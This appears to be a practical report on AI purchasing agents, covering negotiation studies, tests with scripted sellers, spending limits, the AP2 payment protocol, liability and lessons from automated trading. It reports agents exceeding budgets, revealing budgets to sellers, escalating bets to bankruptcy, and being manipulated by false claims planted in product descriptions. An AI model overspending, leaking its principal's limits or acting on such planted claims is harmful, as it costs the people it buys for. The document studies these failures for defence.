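Language-model buyers do raise their offers after a refusal, and sellers can respond by holding out for more. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model that is now very old, as both buyer and seller. In one conversation, the buyer could pay up to $1,100 and the seller needed at least $1,000. The seller rejected an offer of $1,000, so the buyer raised it to $1,050. In its private notes, the seller called this acceptable but wrote, "I believe it is possible to get a higher price," and it asked for $1,200.

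Newer agents almost always negotiate until they reach a deal. In the grocery experiment, between 97.5% and 100% of negotiations ended in a deal, after 2.3 to 4.8 rounds on average. Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations. These are good results when a worthwhile deal exists, as the grocery experiment guaranteed. But they can't show how the same agents would behave with a supplier whose lowest price is more than the goods are worth to the buyer.

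In Zhu and colleagues' tests, some buyers kept bargaining for a lower price after the seller had given its final one, until the negotiation reached the limit of 30 rounds. This was most common with weak models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The extra rounds waste time and add computing charges but don't raise the price. An agent that raises its offer every time the seller refuses would also waste money on the purchase itself.

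In AgenticPay, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored slightly lower as buyers when they faced several sellers instead of one. Claude scored 62.9 with one seller and 60.3 with several. The score combined the buyer's share of the gain with its speed and its success in reaching a deal. The tasks weren't identical, so a small drop means little, but a buyer that used each seller's price to bargain with the others should have done better, since a seller who refuses may lose the sale to a rival. A firm that relies on competition to keep prices down should check that its agent uses competing offers to bargain.

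### Betting again after a loss

A gambling experiment shows more clearly how models behave when trying again can't help. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake, so the player lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. The models could stop at any time, and stopping immediately was the best choice. All six were small or are now old: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, and the open models Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

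With a fixed bet of $10, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%. This comparison changes several things at once, so Lee and colleagues separated them in another experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy | Bet again after the first loss | Average bet | Average rounds |
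|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets every bet at $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| The model chooses one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| The model chooses a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| The model chooses a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

The jump from 5% to 85% came with smaller bets. Once the model could change its bet after a loss, it always kept playing, and the losses added up over about 16 rounds. A limit on the number of rounds or on total spending would have prevented this, but the $70 maximum did not.

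Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash either bet the maximum every round or choose any amount up to it. Even with the same maximum bet, choosing the amount raised the bankruptcy rate, averaged over the three models, by between 7 and 45 percentage points, depending on the maximum. Part of the gap arose because the GPT models often refused to play when the fixed bet was large. But Gemini played almost every game under both rules, and at a maximum of $70 its bankruptcy rate was 62% when it could choose its bets and 20% when it couldn't.

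These three models had prompts that encouraged them to set goals, maximize their winnings and look for hidden patterns. With a plain prompt, two of the three never went bankrupt under either rule, so the wording of the instructions caused many of the bankruptcies.

Goals were especially harmful. In a second game, where the models chose between cashing out and three losing investments, asking them to set their own target increased the bankruptcy rate from 19% to 36%. They also raised the target during play in about half of the games, compared with 11% to 17% otherwise. A buying agent that sets its own target price might raise it in the same way, so the principal should set it.

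Betting resembles bargaining in that the agent chooses an amount after each failure and decides whether to go on. But a bettor who loses forfeits the whole stake, while a buyer whose offer is refused loses only time and perhaps a fee. Raising an offer also improves its chance of success if the old one was too low, which isn't true of raising a bet. And a courier may learn that a buyer always comes back, which a slot machine doesn't do. The betting results are most relevant to purchases where a raise can't help, such as the parcel with the wrong postcode, and to buyers that pay for every attempt. They are weak evidence about how much a current model would overpay a supplier.

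### What better instructions can fix

Adding a sentence or two to the prompt can reduce some of these faults. In early trials, Deng and colleagues' agents sometimes treated their price limit as a target and settled slightly beyond it. The researchers then told the agents that the limit was absolute, that they should end the conversation rather than go even slightly past it, and that they should write down the latest offer next to their limit before each reply. With these instructions, the violations almost disappeared.

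Lee and colleagues told their models that playing the slot machine lost money on average and that stopping at once maximized expected value. Across five models, this cut the average gap in bankruptcy rates between games with freely chosen bets and games with fixed bets from 22 percentage points to 8. Gemini's gap fell from 20 points to 2, and Gemma's from 14 to about zero. LLaMA also improved, but it still went bankrupt in 47% of games when it could choose its bets, so an instruction that works on one model may not be enough for another.

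The firm can also restrict what its agent says. When Liang and Xu limited agents to exchanging numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share of the gain as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The same change shifted results for Google's mid-range and top models in the seller's favor.

Telling an agent to bargain hard may not get it better prices. Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be aggressive, and one told his to open with very low offers. Buyers with aggressive agents didn't pay significantly less than others. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

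### A test with scripted sellers

The firm shouldn't rely on its own impression of how well an agent bargains. In Project Deal, where the average price was about $20, buyers with Opus paid an average of $2.45 less for the same item than buyers with Haiku. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

A better test is to have the agent buy from a scripted seller, a short program whose replies the firm has written in advance. The agent should have the model, instructions and tools it will use at work, but no real money. Because the seller always behaves the same way, any difference between runs comes from the agent. In the examples below, the agent buys parcel deliveries.

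| Scripted seller | What to record | Result to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first offer of $40 or more | Price paid | Slightly above $40 at most |
| Refuses a set number of offers, whatever the amount, then accepts the next | Average raise per refusal | No faster than the firm's own escalation rule |
| Refuses every offer | Whether the agent stops, and after how many offers | It stops by itself every time |
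| Never goes below a price that is over the budget | Purchases over the budget | None |
| Asks for the budget, then asks again with an excuse | Messages that reveal it | None |
| Replies that the card was declined | The agent's next step | It reports the fault and leaves the offer unchanged |

The most informative test uses a seller that refuses a set number of times, because raising the offer gains the agent nothing. Suppose the seller refuses four offers and accepts the fifth, and the agent offers $20, $26, $31, $40 and $48. The agent has added $28 over four refusals, an average of $7 each. This is equivalent to multiplying the offer by the fourth root of 48 ÷ 20, or about 1.24, after each refusal. If the firm wants offers to grow by a factor of at most 1.2, as in the earlier example with two couriers, this agent is raising them too fast.

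An agent that offered $20 five times would have got the same delivery for $20. But it would never buy anything from the seller that wants $40, so the firm needs to run both tests. It should also vary the number of refusals, for example using two, five and ten, since some agents may raise their offers slowly at first and then sharply.

The seller that refuses every offer shows whether the agent ever walks away. The firm should make these runs long enough for the agent to stop by itself, since an agent that stops only when the test ends hasn't walked away. The firm should also read the agent's final messages, because a promise to come back tomorrow with more money gives the seller a reason to wait.

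Detecting rare failures takes many runs. An agent that exceeds its budget in 2.7% of negotiations, as o3 did, has a better than even chance of completing 20 runs without a violation. If the firm sees no violations in 300 runs, it can be fairly confident that the true rate in that kind of negotiation is below 1%. Scripted sellers make this many runs affordable, since only the buyer uses a language model.

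None of this shows what happens when a seller remembers the agent. The firm can have the agent buy the same delivery 20 times in a row, with the same memory it will have in real use, from a seller that always refuses the first three offers. If the opening offers rise from one purchase to the next, the agent is treating its own past payments as the market price.

After the scripted tests, the agent should face sellers that adapt. These should include models from several companies, because results against one company's models may not carry over to another's. When Liang and Xu had each model bargain with a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The firm can take some of its test situations from the 4,561 bargaining scenarios that Miceli-Barone and colleagues have published, and the code for AgenticPay is also public.

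If the agent will deal with people, the firm should test it on people too. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), laboratory participants divided 100 points with another person or with a GPT-based agent. They offered the agent less than they offered a person, but took no longer to reach agreement. When the agent's earnings could go to another participant, people became more willing to accept its unfair offers, but their own offers didn't become significantly more generous. A supplier may likewise demand more from a program than from a human buyer.

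The last test is to buy the same item under different budgets. Suppose the seller refuses three offers and accepts the fourth. With a budget of $100, the agent pays $50 on average, and with a budget of $200 it pays $55. The leak is the difference in price divided by the difference in budget:

($55 − $50) ÷ ($200 − $100) = 0.05, or 5 cents for each extra dollar.

The buyer should pay no more with the larger budget, because the seller and the item are the same in both cases. Both budgets must be well above the likely price, or the smaller one will hold the price down by itself. Zhu and colleagues used budgets that, for a $1,000 product with a wholesale cost of $800, would run from $640 to $1,200. A price gap of $90 over that range is about 16 cents per extra dollar of budget, but an unknown part of the gap comes from budgets that were too small for an ordinary purchase.

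With a leak of 5 cents per extra dollar of budget, raising the budget from $100 to $200 would cost the firm $5,000 over 1,000 deliveries and gain it nothing. If the price kept rising at the same rate, an agent with a $1,000 budget would pay $95 for the same delivery.

The firm also has to rule out chance. If prices typically vary by about $5 from run to run, five runs at each budget leave a margin of error of about $6, so a $5 difference could be a coincidence. With 50 runs at each budget, the margin is about $2, so the same difference would very probably reflect a real leak.

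This calculation only shows whether the budget affects the agent's offers. To find out whether the agent's words reveal the budget, the firm can have another model estimate it from the conversations, as Alavi and Nozari did, and then calculate how much the estimate rises with each extra dollar of budget. If either result is well above zero, the simplest remedy is to give the agent a lower figure, close to the expected price, and enforce the real limit outside the model. The firm should then run the tests again, and repeat them whenever the model or its instructions change.

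## Setting and enforcing spending limits

An agent that behaves well in hundreds of tests can still meet a fault, a dishonest seller or a group of couriers that the tests didn't include. The firm therefore needs spending limits that the agent can't change. It needs several because no single limit prevents every kind of overspending.

### What each limit stops

| What the firm limits | Failure it stops | What can still go wrong |
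|---|---|---|
| Price of one purchase | A single absurd price | Every purchase costs the maximum |
| Number and size of raises | A rapid climb, or raises during an outage | The first offer is already too high |
| Number of purchases and attempts | Duplicate orders and endless paid retries | Each purchase is overpriced |
| Spending per counterparty | One supplier taking most of the budget | Several suppliers hold out together |
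| Total spending per day | A large loss from any cause | The money runs out and purchases stop |
| Spending by all agents together | Many agents overspending while each keeps to its own limit | One agent uses up the others' money |

A ceiling on each payment doesn't stop repeated small payments from adding up. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report paid an average of just over $3 a request, so a $5 ceiling would probably have allowed most of its spending. A limit on the daily total or the number of attempts would have stopped it.

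Limits on raises should cover both their number and their size. If the program may raise an offer three times, by at most 20% each time, a $20 offer can't go above $34.56, even if a fault makes every offer fail. These limits don't stop prices from climbing from job to job if the program starts each job at the price of the last one.

A limit per counterparty, such as 40% of the day's spending, keeps one courier company from taking the whole budget. A company can easily get around the limit by trading under several names, and the limit may force the buying firm to leave its cheapest supplier partway through the day.

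### An example with 200 deliveries a day

Suppose the firm now sends 200 parcels a day and normally pays $20 for each, or $4,000 in total. Its program doubles the offer after each refusal, up to a ceiling of $160, which it reaches after three refusals. If every courier learns to wait for the $160 offer, the firm pays 200 × $160 = $32,000 a day, even though no payment exceeds the ceiling.

The firm adds a daily limit of $6,000, which is 50% more than it normally spends. At $160 each, that pays for only 37 deliveries, so the limit curbs overpayment but leaves the other 163 parcels in the warehouse.

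| Limits | Spending if every courier waits for the highest price | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| $160 ceiling | $32,000 | 200 |
| $160 ceiling, $6,000 a day | $5,920 | 37 |
| $30 ceiling, $6,000 a day | $6,000 | 200 |
| $160 ceiling, $2,000 a day for raises above $20 | $2,240, plus $20 for each later delivery | 14, plus any that couriers accept at $20 |

Whether the daily limit helped depends on what the parcels are worth. If each is worth $200 to the firm, the limit saves $26,080 in payments but prevents deliveries worth $32,600, so the firm would have done better that day without it. The limit is most valuable when the extra purchases are worth nothing, as with duplicate orders, or when the firm can't afford to lose $32,000.

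The $6,000 daily limit in the third row covers exactly 200 purchases at the $30 ceiling. With that ceiling, however, the automated buyer can buy nothing on a day when couriers really need $40. A firm can handle such days by letting a manager approve higher offers one at a time.

The last row limits the total that the program may pay above the usual $20. Fourteen deliveries at $160 use up $1,960 of this allowance, and the program then offers only $20 for the rest of the day. Some couriers who were holding out for a higher offer may accept this one, since it won't rise again that day. If none do, the firm gets 14 deliveries instead of 37.

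A daily limit can also run out early. If the 200 jobs are spread evenly over ten hours, 37 purchases at $160 use up the limit in under two hours, and even urgent parcels fail that afternoon. An hourly limit of $600 would buy only three deliveries an hour at that price, or 30 over the day. But a manager who noticed the problem after an hour would have lost no more than $600 and could fix it that morning.

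### When the ceiling becomes the price

A seller with no competitors who knows the buyer's spending limit will refuse offers until they reach it, as in the earlier auction example. Lowering the limit reduces the price of each purchase, but the seller may still hold out for the maximum.

Keeping the ceiling secret helps more if the ceiling also varies. For example, a program might raise its offer in small steps to a single courier whose cost is $15. If he knows the ceiling is $40, he waits for $40. If the program instead draws a new ceiling for each job, equally likely to be anything from $30 to $50, then waiting for a price of x gains him x − $15 with a probability of ($50 − x)/$20. His expected gain is highest if he accepts at $32.50. The average ceiling is still $40, but the firm pays $7.50 less per completed job and loses one job in eight. It has to let those jobs go, or the courier will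 learn to ignore the ceiling.

The firm should keep the true limit from the agent too, since agents often reveal their budgets. A separate program can store the limit and approve or reject each offer. Its rejection message shouldn't mention the limit, or the agent could pass it on. An agent can still find the limit by trying $50, then $45, then $40 until an offer is approved, so the program should allow only one or two rejections per job before referring the job to a person.

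A ceiling based on outside prices is harder for couriers to influence than one based on what the firm paid last week. Suppose the firm collects three published courier rates each morning and sets the ceiling at 1.25 times the middle one, but never above the $70 taxi fare. If the rates are $24, $28 and $35, the ceiling is $35. On a snowy day with rates of $40, $48 and $60, it rises to $60 without anyone refusing an offer. This works only if the rates come from companies that don't expect to sell to the firm that day, because a bidder who knew the formula could inflate its quote.

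### Checking an offer before it goes out

A language model may exceed a spending limit that is written only into its instructions, for example if a seller's messages persuade it to. A limit enforced by ordinary code between the model and the money is much harder to break, because the code applies it regardless of what a seller writes. The agent should have no card number, password or other access to the money that bypasses this code.

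The spending limit has to be checked before the agent makes an offer. If the agent offers $160 and a courier accepts, the firm may owe $160 even if its payment system later blocks the transfer.

1. The agent proposes an amount, a counterparty and a job number.
2. The code confirms that nobody has already taken this job, which prevents duplicate purchases.
3. It compares the amount with every limit that applies.
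4. It reserves the money, so that no other agent can spend it.
5. It sends the offer.
6. When the job is done or the offer lapses, it records the actual cost and releases the rest.

Reserving money before each purchase matters when several agents buy at once. Suppose the firm has spent $5,900 of its $6,000 daily limit and ten agents check the balance in the same second. Each finds $100 left and pays $80, which brings the day's total to $6,700. If the system reserves the first agent's $80 before the other nine check, they find only $20 left and stop.

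*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, reproduces this situation with model fees. Three copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 shared a budget of 60 units, and each allowed 31 units for its request. In the unsafe version, each copy checked the balance before its request and recorded the cost afterward, so all three could pass the check before any recorded a cost. When run with a larger budget, the three requests cost 69 units in total, more than the original 60. In the safe version, the program reserved 31 units before each request and refunded the unused units afterward. The first reservation leaves 29 units, too few for a second request to start at the same time.

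Reserving too much blocks good purchases. If 50 agents each reserve the $160 ceiling, the reservations total $8,000, although the agents would normally spend $1,000 between them. The firm can instead reserve only the current offer and increase the reservation with each raise.

The code also has to handle payments whose result is unclear, such as when the connection drops after the request goes out. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, releases a reservation only when certain that the action never started. If the result is unclear and the system has no better measurement, it counts the maximum as spent. A purchasing program can follow the same rule until the bank statement arrives, and it should not pay again in the meantime.

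A prepaid balance is one of the simplest hard limits, as long as nothing refills it automatically. If a company card tops up a $6,000 balance whenever it falls below $500, the real limit is the card's. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Pricing page*, a user complained that with automatic recharge on, spending on the company's prepaid credit stopped only when the card reached its own limit.

### What the agent should do when blocked

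A blocked agent should stop, leave its offers unchanged and report which limit it reached. It shouldn't retry, because the limit will still apply. It also shouldn't split a $160 purchase into two payments of $80 or look for another card. The code can prevent splitting by applying the limit to the total of all payments with the same job number.

An automated buyer can misread the error it gets when it reaches a spending limit. According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic's guide to restrictions on the use of its models, a customer who reaches the monthly spending cap gets the same general error as one who sends requests too fast. Waiting a few seconds fixes the second problem, but once the cap is reached, every retry fails until access resumes, which may take weeks. The buyer's software needs to read a more detailed code in the error message to tell the two apart.

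A person should decide whether to raise the limit. In Anthropic's product for large companies, employees can ask for a higher limit and an administrator approves or denies each request. This also works for a purchasing agent if the request includes the job, the offers so far and the best alternative. An administrator who sees only "limit reached, increase to $12,000?" will probably approve it because parcels are waiting.

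### Alerts and hard limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers who pay OpenAI or Anthropic to run models can set hard spending limits, as well as alerts that let spending continue. These controls cover the cost of running the agent, not what the agent buys, but any spending limit involves similar choices.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a monthly limit that doesn't block requests unless the customer turns on a separate setting called "Enforce a hard limit." The customer can apply this setting to the whole organization or to one project. OpenAI warns that the block isn't instantaneous, so spending can slightly exceed the limit.

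OpenAI has changed what its spending limits do. In May 2024 the software developer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed a new project limit that rejected any request over the monthly figure. A customer later wrote in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications, and that the documentation was wrong. A customer who set a limit in 2024 and never checked it again could have lost the protection without knowing. The safest way to find out whether a limit blocks requests is to set it to a few dollars and try to exceed it, repeating the test every few months.

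Anthropic caps most customers' spending by default, at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month depending on their history with the company. Customers can set lower limits for their whole organization and for individual workspaces. A limit on the default workspace may not count or stop some use, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. Only the organization-wide limit covers all use.

Anthropic also offers a gateway, a server that companies can use to route their developers' requests to Claude. The documentation openly describes what a spending limit can miss, which is unusual.

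- **Cost comes after the check.** The gateway checks a developer's past spending before each request but adds the new cost only after the response. Requests already running can therefore take the total over the limit. In a purchasing system built this way, ten agents that each pay up to $160 could overshoot by $1,600.
- **A group limit isn't shared.** A limit of $500 a month for a group gives each member $500. With 200 members, the group can spend $100,000.
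- **The check can fail.** If the gateway can't reach its spending records within two seconds, it lets the request through unless the company has chosen to block requests in that situation.

Whether to block purchases when the system can't check the balance depends on what the buyer is ordering. A firm that orders routine stationery should block them. A hospital ordering blood might prefer to allow them, with a low limit on each, and reconcile the accounts later.

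Alerts are still useful before a hard limit takes effect. The gateway's coding tool warns developers when they pass 75% of their limit and again at 95%. How much a warning helps depends on how quickly spending reaches the limit. In the parcel example, spending at $160 a delivery goes from 75% to 100% of $6,000 in about half an hour, which gives a manager at a desk time to respond, but not one who is asleep. Monthly limits take even longer to stop runaway spending. A limit of $120,000 a month matches the firm's normal spending of $4,000 a day, but at $32,000 a day it would block nothing until the fourth day.

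### How AP2 authorizes a payment

Banks and sellers can't use limits inside the firm's own software to check what the firm has authorized. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give them evidence of that authorization. It uses mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an agent may buy and for how much. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases that an agent completes while its user is away.

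AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes separate mandates for the order and the payment. Each has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which covers one finished order.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One lists acceptable delivery services and courier companies. The other might allow up to $40 per payment and $6,000 in total, and expire at 6 p.m.
2. A manager reads both on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them. They contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
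3. The manager leaves. The agent puts together an order, and the courier company signs it, including the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that order. Both carry a digital fingerprint of the order, so nobody can attach the payment to a different one.
5. The firm's wallet provider checks the signatures and the limits, then releases a payment token for this order.
6. The courier company checks the order mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order.
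7. Both send back signed receipts.

If the manager is present, she approves the finished order directly and the open mandates aren't needed.

AP2 can limit the amount of each payment, the total spent, the number of payments, the dates, the payees and the items. None of the limits it defines covers raises, because a refused offer never becomes a payment, so the firm has to limit raises in its own software. The limit on total spending applies to a single mandate, so ten agents with ten mandates can each spend $6,000 unless their shared account also has a limit.

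To stop an agent from spending the same authorization twice, AP2 forbids it to sign an order that overlaps an earlier one until the seller or wallet has rejected the earlier order. The wallet provider may reject overlapping payments but doesn't have to. AP2 recommends putting the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that checks each order first, like the check in the parcel example.

AP2 can also reveal the buyer's maximum to the merchant, because the payment processor has to see the maximum to check it, and AP2 allows a merchant to be its own payment processor. The merchant has already signed its price by then and can't raise it, but it could remember the maximum for the next sale. A maximum close to the expected price reveals less.

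The documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. A developer who confuses cents with dollars could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which is turning it into a common standard. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines what a user has authorized, and Verifiable Intent is used to prove it later to a bank or merchant.

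### What a valid signature leaves open

These systems verify that the right person authorized the agent and that the payment stayed within that authority, but not that the price was sensible. If the manager signs a mandate for up to $160 and the agent pays $160 for a $20 delivery, every signature is still valid.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early study of attacks on AP2, pointed out that the protocol controls what an agent executes but not how it decides. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of system. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they demonstrated the attacks on a system they built themselves. Their results show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen to real buyers.

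*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports the most relevant test for a buyer worried about price. The researchers added a false factual claim to a seller's product description, for example about whether a cheaper product was still available. The claim contained no instruction to the agent. With 17 Google models, the agent chose the more expensive product because of the claim in 23% to 73% of cases. The rate was 41% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Claude Opus 5. The orders were technically genuine, because each contained a real product at its listed price.

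Louck and colleagues also checked which attacks AP2's own limits would catch. They applied the limits to tampered orders from 27 models.

| Type of tampering | Orders | Limit that applies | Orders rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | List of allowed payees | All |
| Price raised from $349 to about $401 | 534 | Maximum of $349 | All |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | Tight maximum | All |
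| Unrequested extra, same total | 597 | Maximum of $349 | None |

A tight limit stopped every order for a more expensive product, but a generous one would have let such orders through. According to its documentation, AP2 relies on such limits to contain the damage, on the assumption that nobody can fully prevent manipulation of an agent. The limits only work if someone fills them in, and Louck and colleagues found them empty in AP2's sample software for purchases with the user present.

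One proposed rule is that an agent should ask before choosing the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the user has stated a budget. In tests, the rule flagged all 68 manipulated orders. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a better product that stated no budget, but none of the eight that stated one. The exception for stated budgets is a problem for automated buyers, because a firm that set a budget of $160 would not be asked before its agent chose a $150 courier over a suitable $20 one.

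### Card and wallet controls

A firm can limit spending with virtual cards, which are card numbers created for a particular use, even if sellers haven't adopted AP2. It can often set a card's spending limit, expiry date and permitted type of merchant. For example, a card with a $40 limit for sending one parcel works with any courier company that takes cards. The limit isn't always exact, because some merchants can charge slightly more than the amount first approved, for instance when they add a tip.

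Large payment companies added products for agents in the autumn of 2026. Mastercard added risk services to its Agent Pay program in September (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments*, 2026). Visa released a new version of its wallet for agents on November 22 (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026), and PayPal's terms for a new type of agent payment took effect the next day (PYMNTS, *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents (Adams, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, 2026).

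A low card limit, a short list of payees and an early expiry date are more useful than identification to a firm whose own agent pays too much. Identification helps a seller or bank recognize an impostor, but it does little when the overpaying agent is correctly identified.

### Who bears the loss

A firm whose agent overpays within its spending limits will usually bear the loss. American law limits a customer's losses from unauthorized card and account use, but an agent that the firm set up and gave a card to generally has authority to use it. The rules also exclude transactions from which the customer benefits, and a firm still benefits from an overpriced purchase if it receives the goods.

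Businesses have less protection than consumers. Regulation E, the federal rules on electronic transfers, covers only personal accounts. For business bank transfers, most states follow Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. A business can then bear the loss even from a transfer it never authorized, if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that they had agreed on.

Liability is hard to determine when a consumer's agent breaks its instructions. Regulation E doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the consumer gave someone the means to make it, unless the consumer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Whether this rule applies to software is unsettled. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in November also discussed banks' lack of evidence, since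 a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

AP2's mandates would supply that evidence, but its documentation leaves others to handle disputes. If a consumer signed a limit of $40 and the agent paid $60, the mandate shows that the payment exceeded the limit. But a mandate can also count against the buyer, because it shows that a firm that signed a limit of $160 agreed to pay that much.

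The firm also can't expect to cancel a deal just because a program made it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. *Quoine v B2C2* concerned a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017 that led its software to buy ether on customers' behalf at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, and he hadn't foreseen the fault.

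On that reasoning, a seller who wrote a program to profit from a buyer's malfunction would be in a weaker position. A seller who lied about its stock might also owe the buyer compensation under ordinary rules on misrepresentation. But a courier who refuses $20, holds out for a higher offer and later accepts $160 has only bargained well.

### Lessons from automated trading

Stock markets dealt with runaway buying programs long before language models. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In October 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, issued an order that explained the causes and fined the firm $12 million.

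Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. On that server, incoming orders activated an old function the firm no longer used. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but an earlier change had disconnected it from the part of the system that counted them. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders and traded 397 million shares. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the old function run there too.

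Knight's systems sent 97 internal emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't act on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit that wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Knight's program was repeating orders rather than raising offers, but a purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it failed to record that a courier had accepted and kept hiring others for the same parcel.

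The SEC adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in 2010, and Knight was the first firm it penalized for breaking the rule. Before an order reaches the market, the broker must block it if it exceeds a set credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off.

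The EU's equivalent, RTS 6, has applied to algorithmic trading firms since January 2018. It requires price collars, which block orders priced too far from set values. It also requires limits on the value and volume of each order and on the number of messages a firm sends. Another control disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms also need a kill switch that cancels all their unfilled orders, and alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

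Most of these controls transfer easily to purchasing.

| Trading control | Equivalent for the parcel program | Needs a reference price? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | Ceiling on each delivery | No |
| Capital limit for the whole firm | Daily limit for all agents together | No |
| Duplicate check | One purchase per job number | No |
| Message limit | Maximum number of offers per minute | No |
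| Limit on repeated runs | Stop after a set number of raises until a person restarts the program | No |
| Kill switch | Withdraw all open offers and block new ones | No |
| Price collar | Block offers too far from the going rate | Yes |

The limit on repeated runs is probably the most useful one to copy. If the program normally raises 30 offers a day, the firm can have it stop after 60. This works whether couriers are holding out for higher offers, addresses are wrong or there is an outage, so the program doesn't have to identify the cause. A kill switch is less effective in purchasing than in trading, because a courier who has already accepted an offer may be on the way, and the firm will have to pay.

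A price collar needs a current market price, which most buyers don't have. A busy share has a public price that changes by the second, so a broker can block an order 10% above it. Nobody publishes a price for delivering one parcel across town on a particular day. Buyers can instead use quotes, published rates, the cost of a taxi or the firm's own past payments. Past payments are the easiest to obtain but the most dangerous, because a collar set at 10% above last week's average allows the price to double in about seven and a half weeks.

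The firm also has to decide what its program does when the reference price is missing. In the Singapore case, the seller's program used a preset price when it had too little market data, and the trades were made at that price. A purchasing program without a current outside price should keep its last approved ceiling and stop raising its offers, or refer the decision to a person. A custom part with one supplier may have no outside price, so the firm can base a collar only on its own estimate of the cost, and a person should approve any price above the collar.

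## Detecting exploitation and changing the method of purchase

Spending limits keep a loss from growing, but they don't show why couriers refuse low offers. Couriers may need more money, or they may expect the program to offer more if they wait. The firm can draw a tentative answer from its records and test it with a fixed-price trial. If couriers are holding out, the firm can switch to a purchase method that doesn't reward waiting.

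### Warning signs in purchase records

The firm needs a log of every offer that records its amount and time, which couriers saw it and how each responded. Payment records aren't enough because they leave out refusals.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers accept fewer first offers while outside prices hold steady | The jobs have become harder, or the cheapest couriers have left | Compare similar jobs offered to the same couriers |
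| Acceptances come just after a raise | The new offer puts the job back at the top of couriers' screens | Repost some jobs at the old price and look for the same burst |
| Acceptances pile up at the ceiling | Couriers' costs happen to lie close to it | Announce a lower ceiling for some jobs and count how many fail |
| A courier refuses a job and later takes it for more | She was finishing another delivery | Check whether she was free, and what she accepted for similar jobs before |
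| Prices rise and fall in a regular pattern | Demand and traffic follow the same pattern | Compare with outside prices at the same hours |

A burst of acceptances after each raise is weak evidence of exploitation, because honest refusals produce bursts too. A courier who needs at least $25 ignores an offer of $23 and takes $28 as soon as it appears.

A cluster of accepted offers at the maximum price is easier to investigate. Suppose the program offers $23, $28, $33 and $40, and couriers accept half of all jobs at $40. For a random fifth of jobs, the firm announces that the last offer will be $36. If the minimum amounts that the $40 couriers need are spread evenly between $33 and $40, more than half of them will refuse $36 and many more jobs will fail. If they were only waiting for the last offer, nearly all will accept $36.

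One cause can produce several signs at once. For example, when couriers are scarce, a smaller share of first offers is accepted and more jobs reach the ceiling, but published rates may take weeks to reflect the shortage.

### The fixed-price trial

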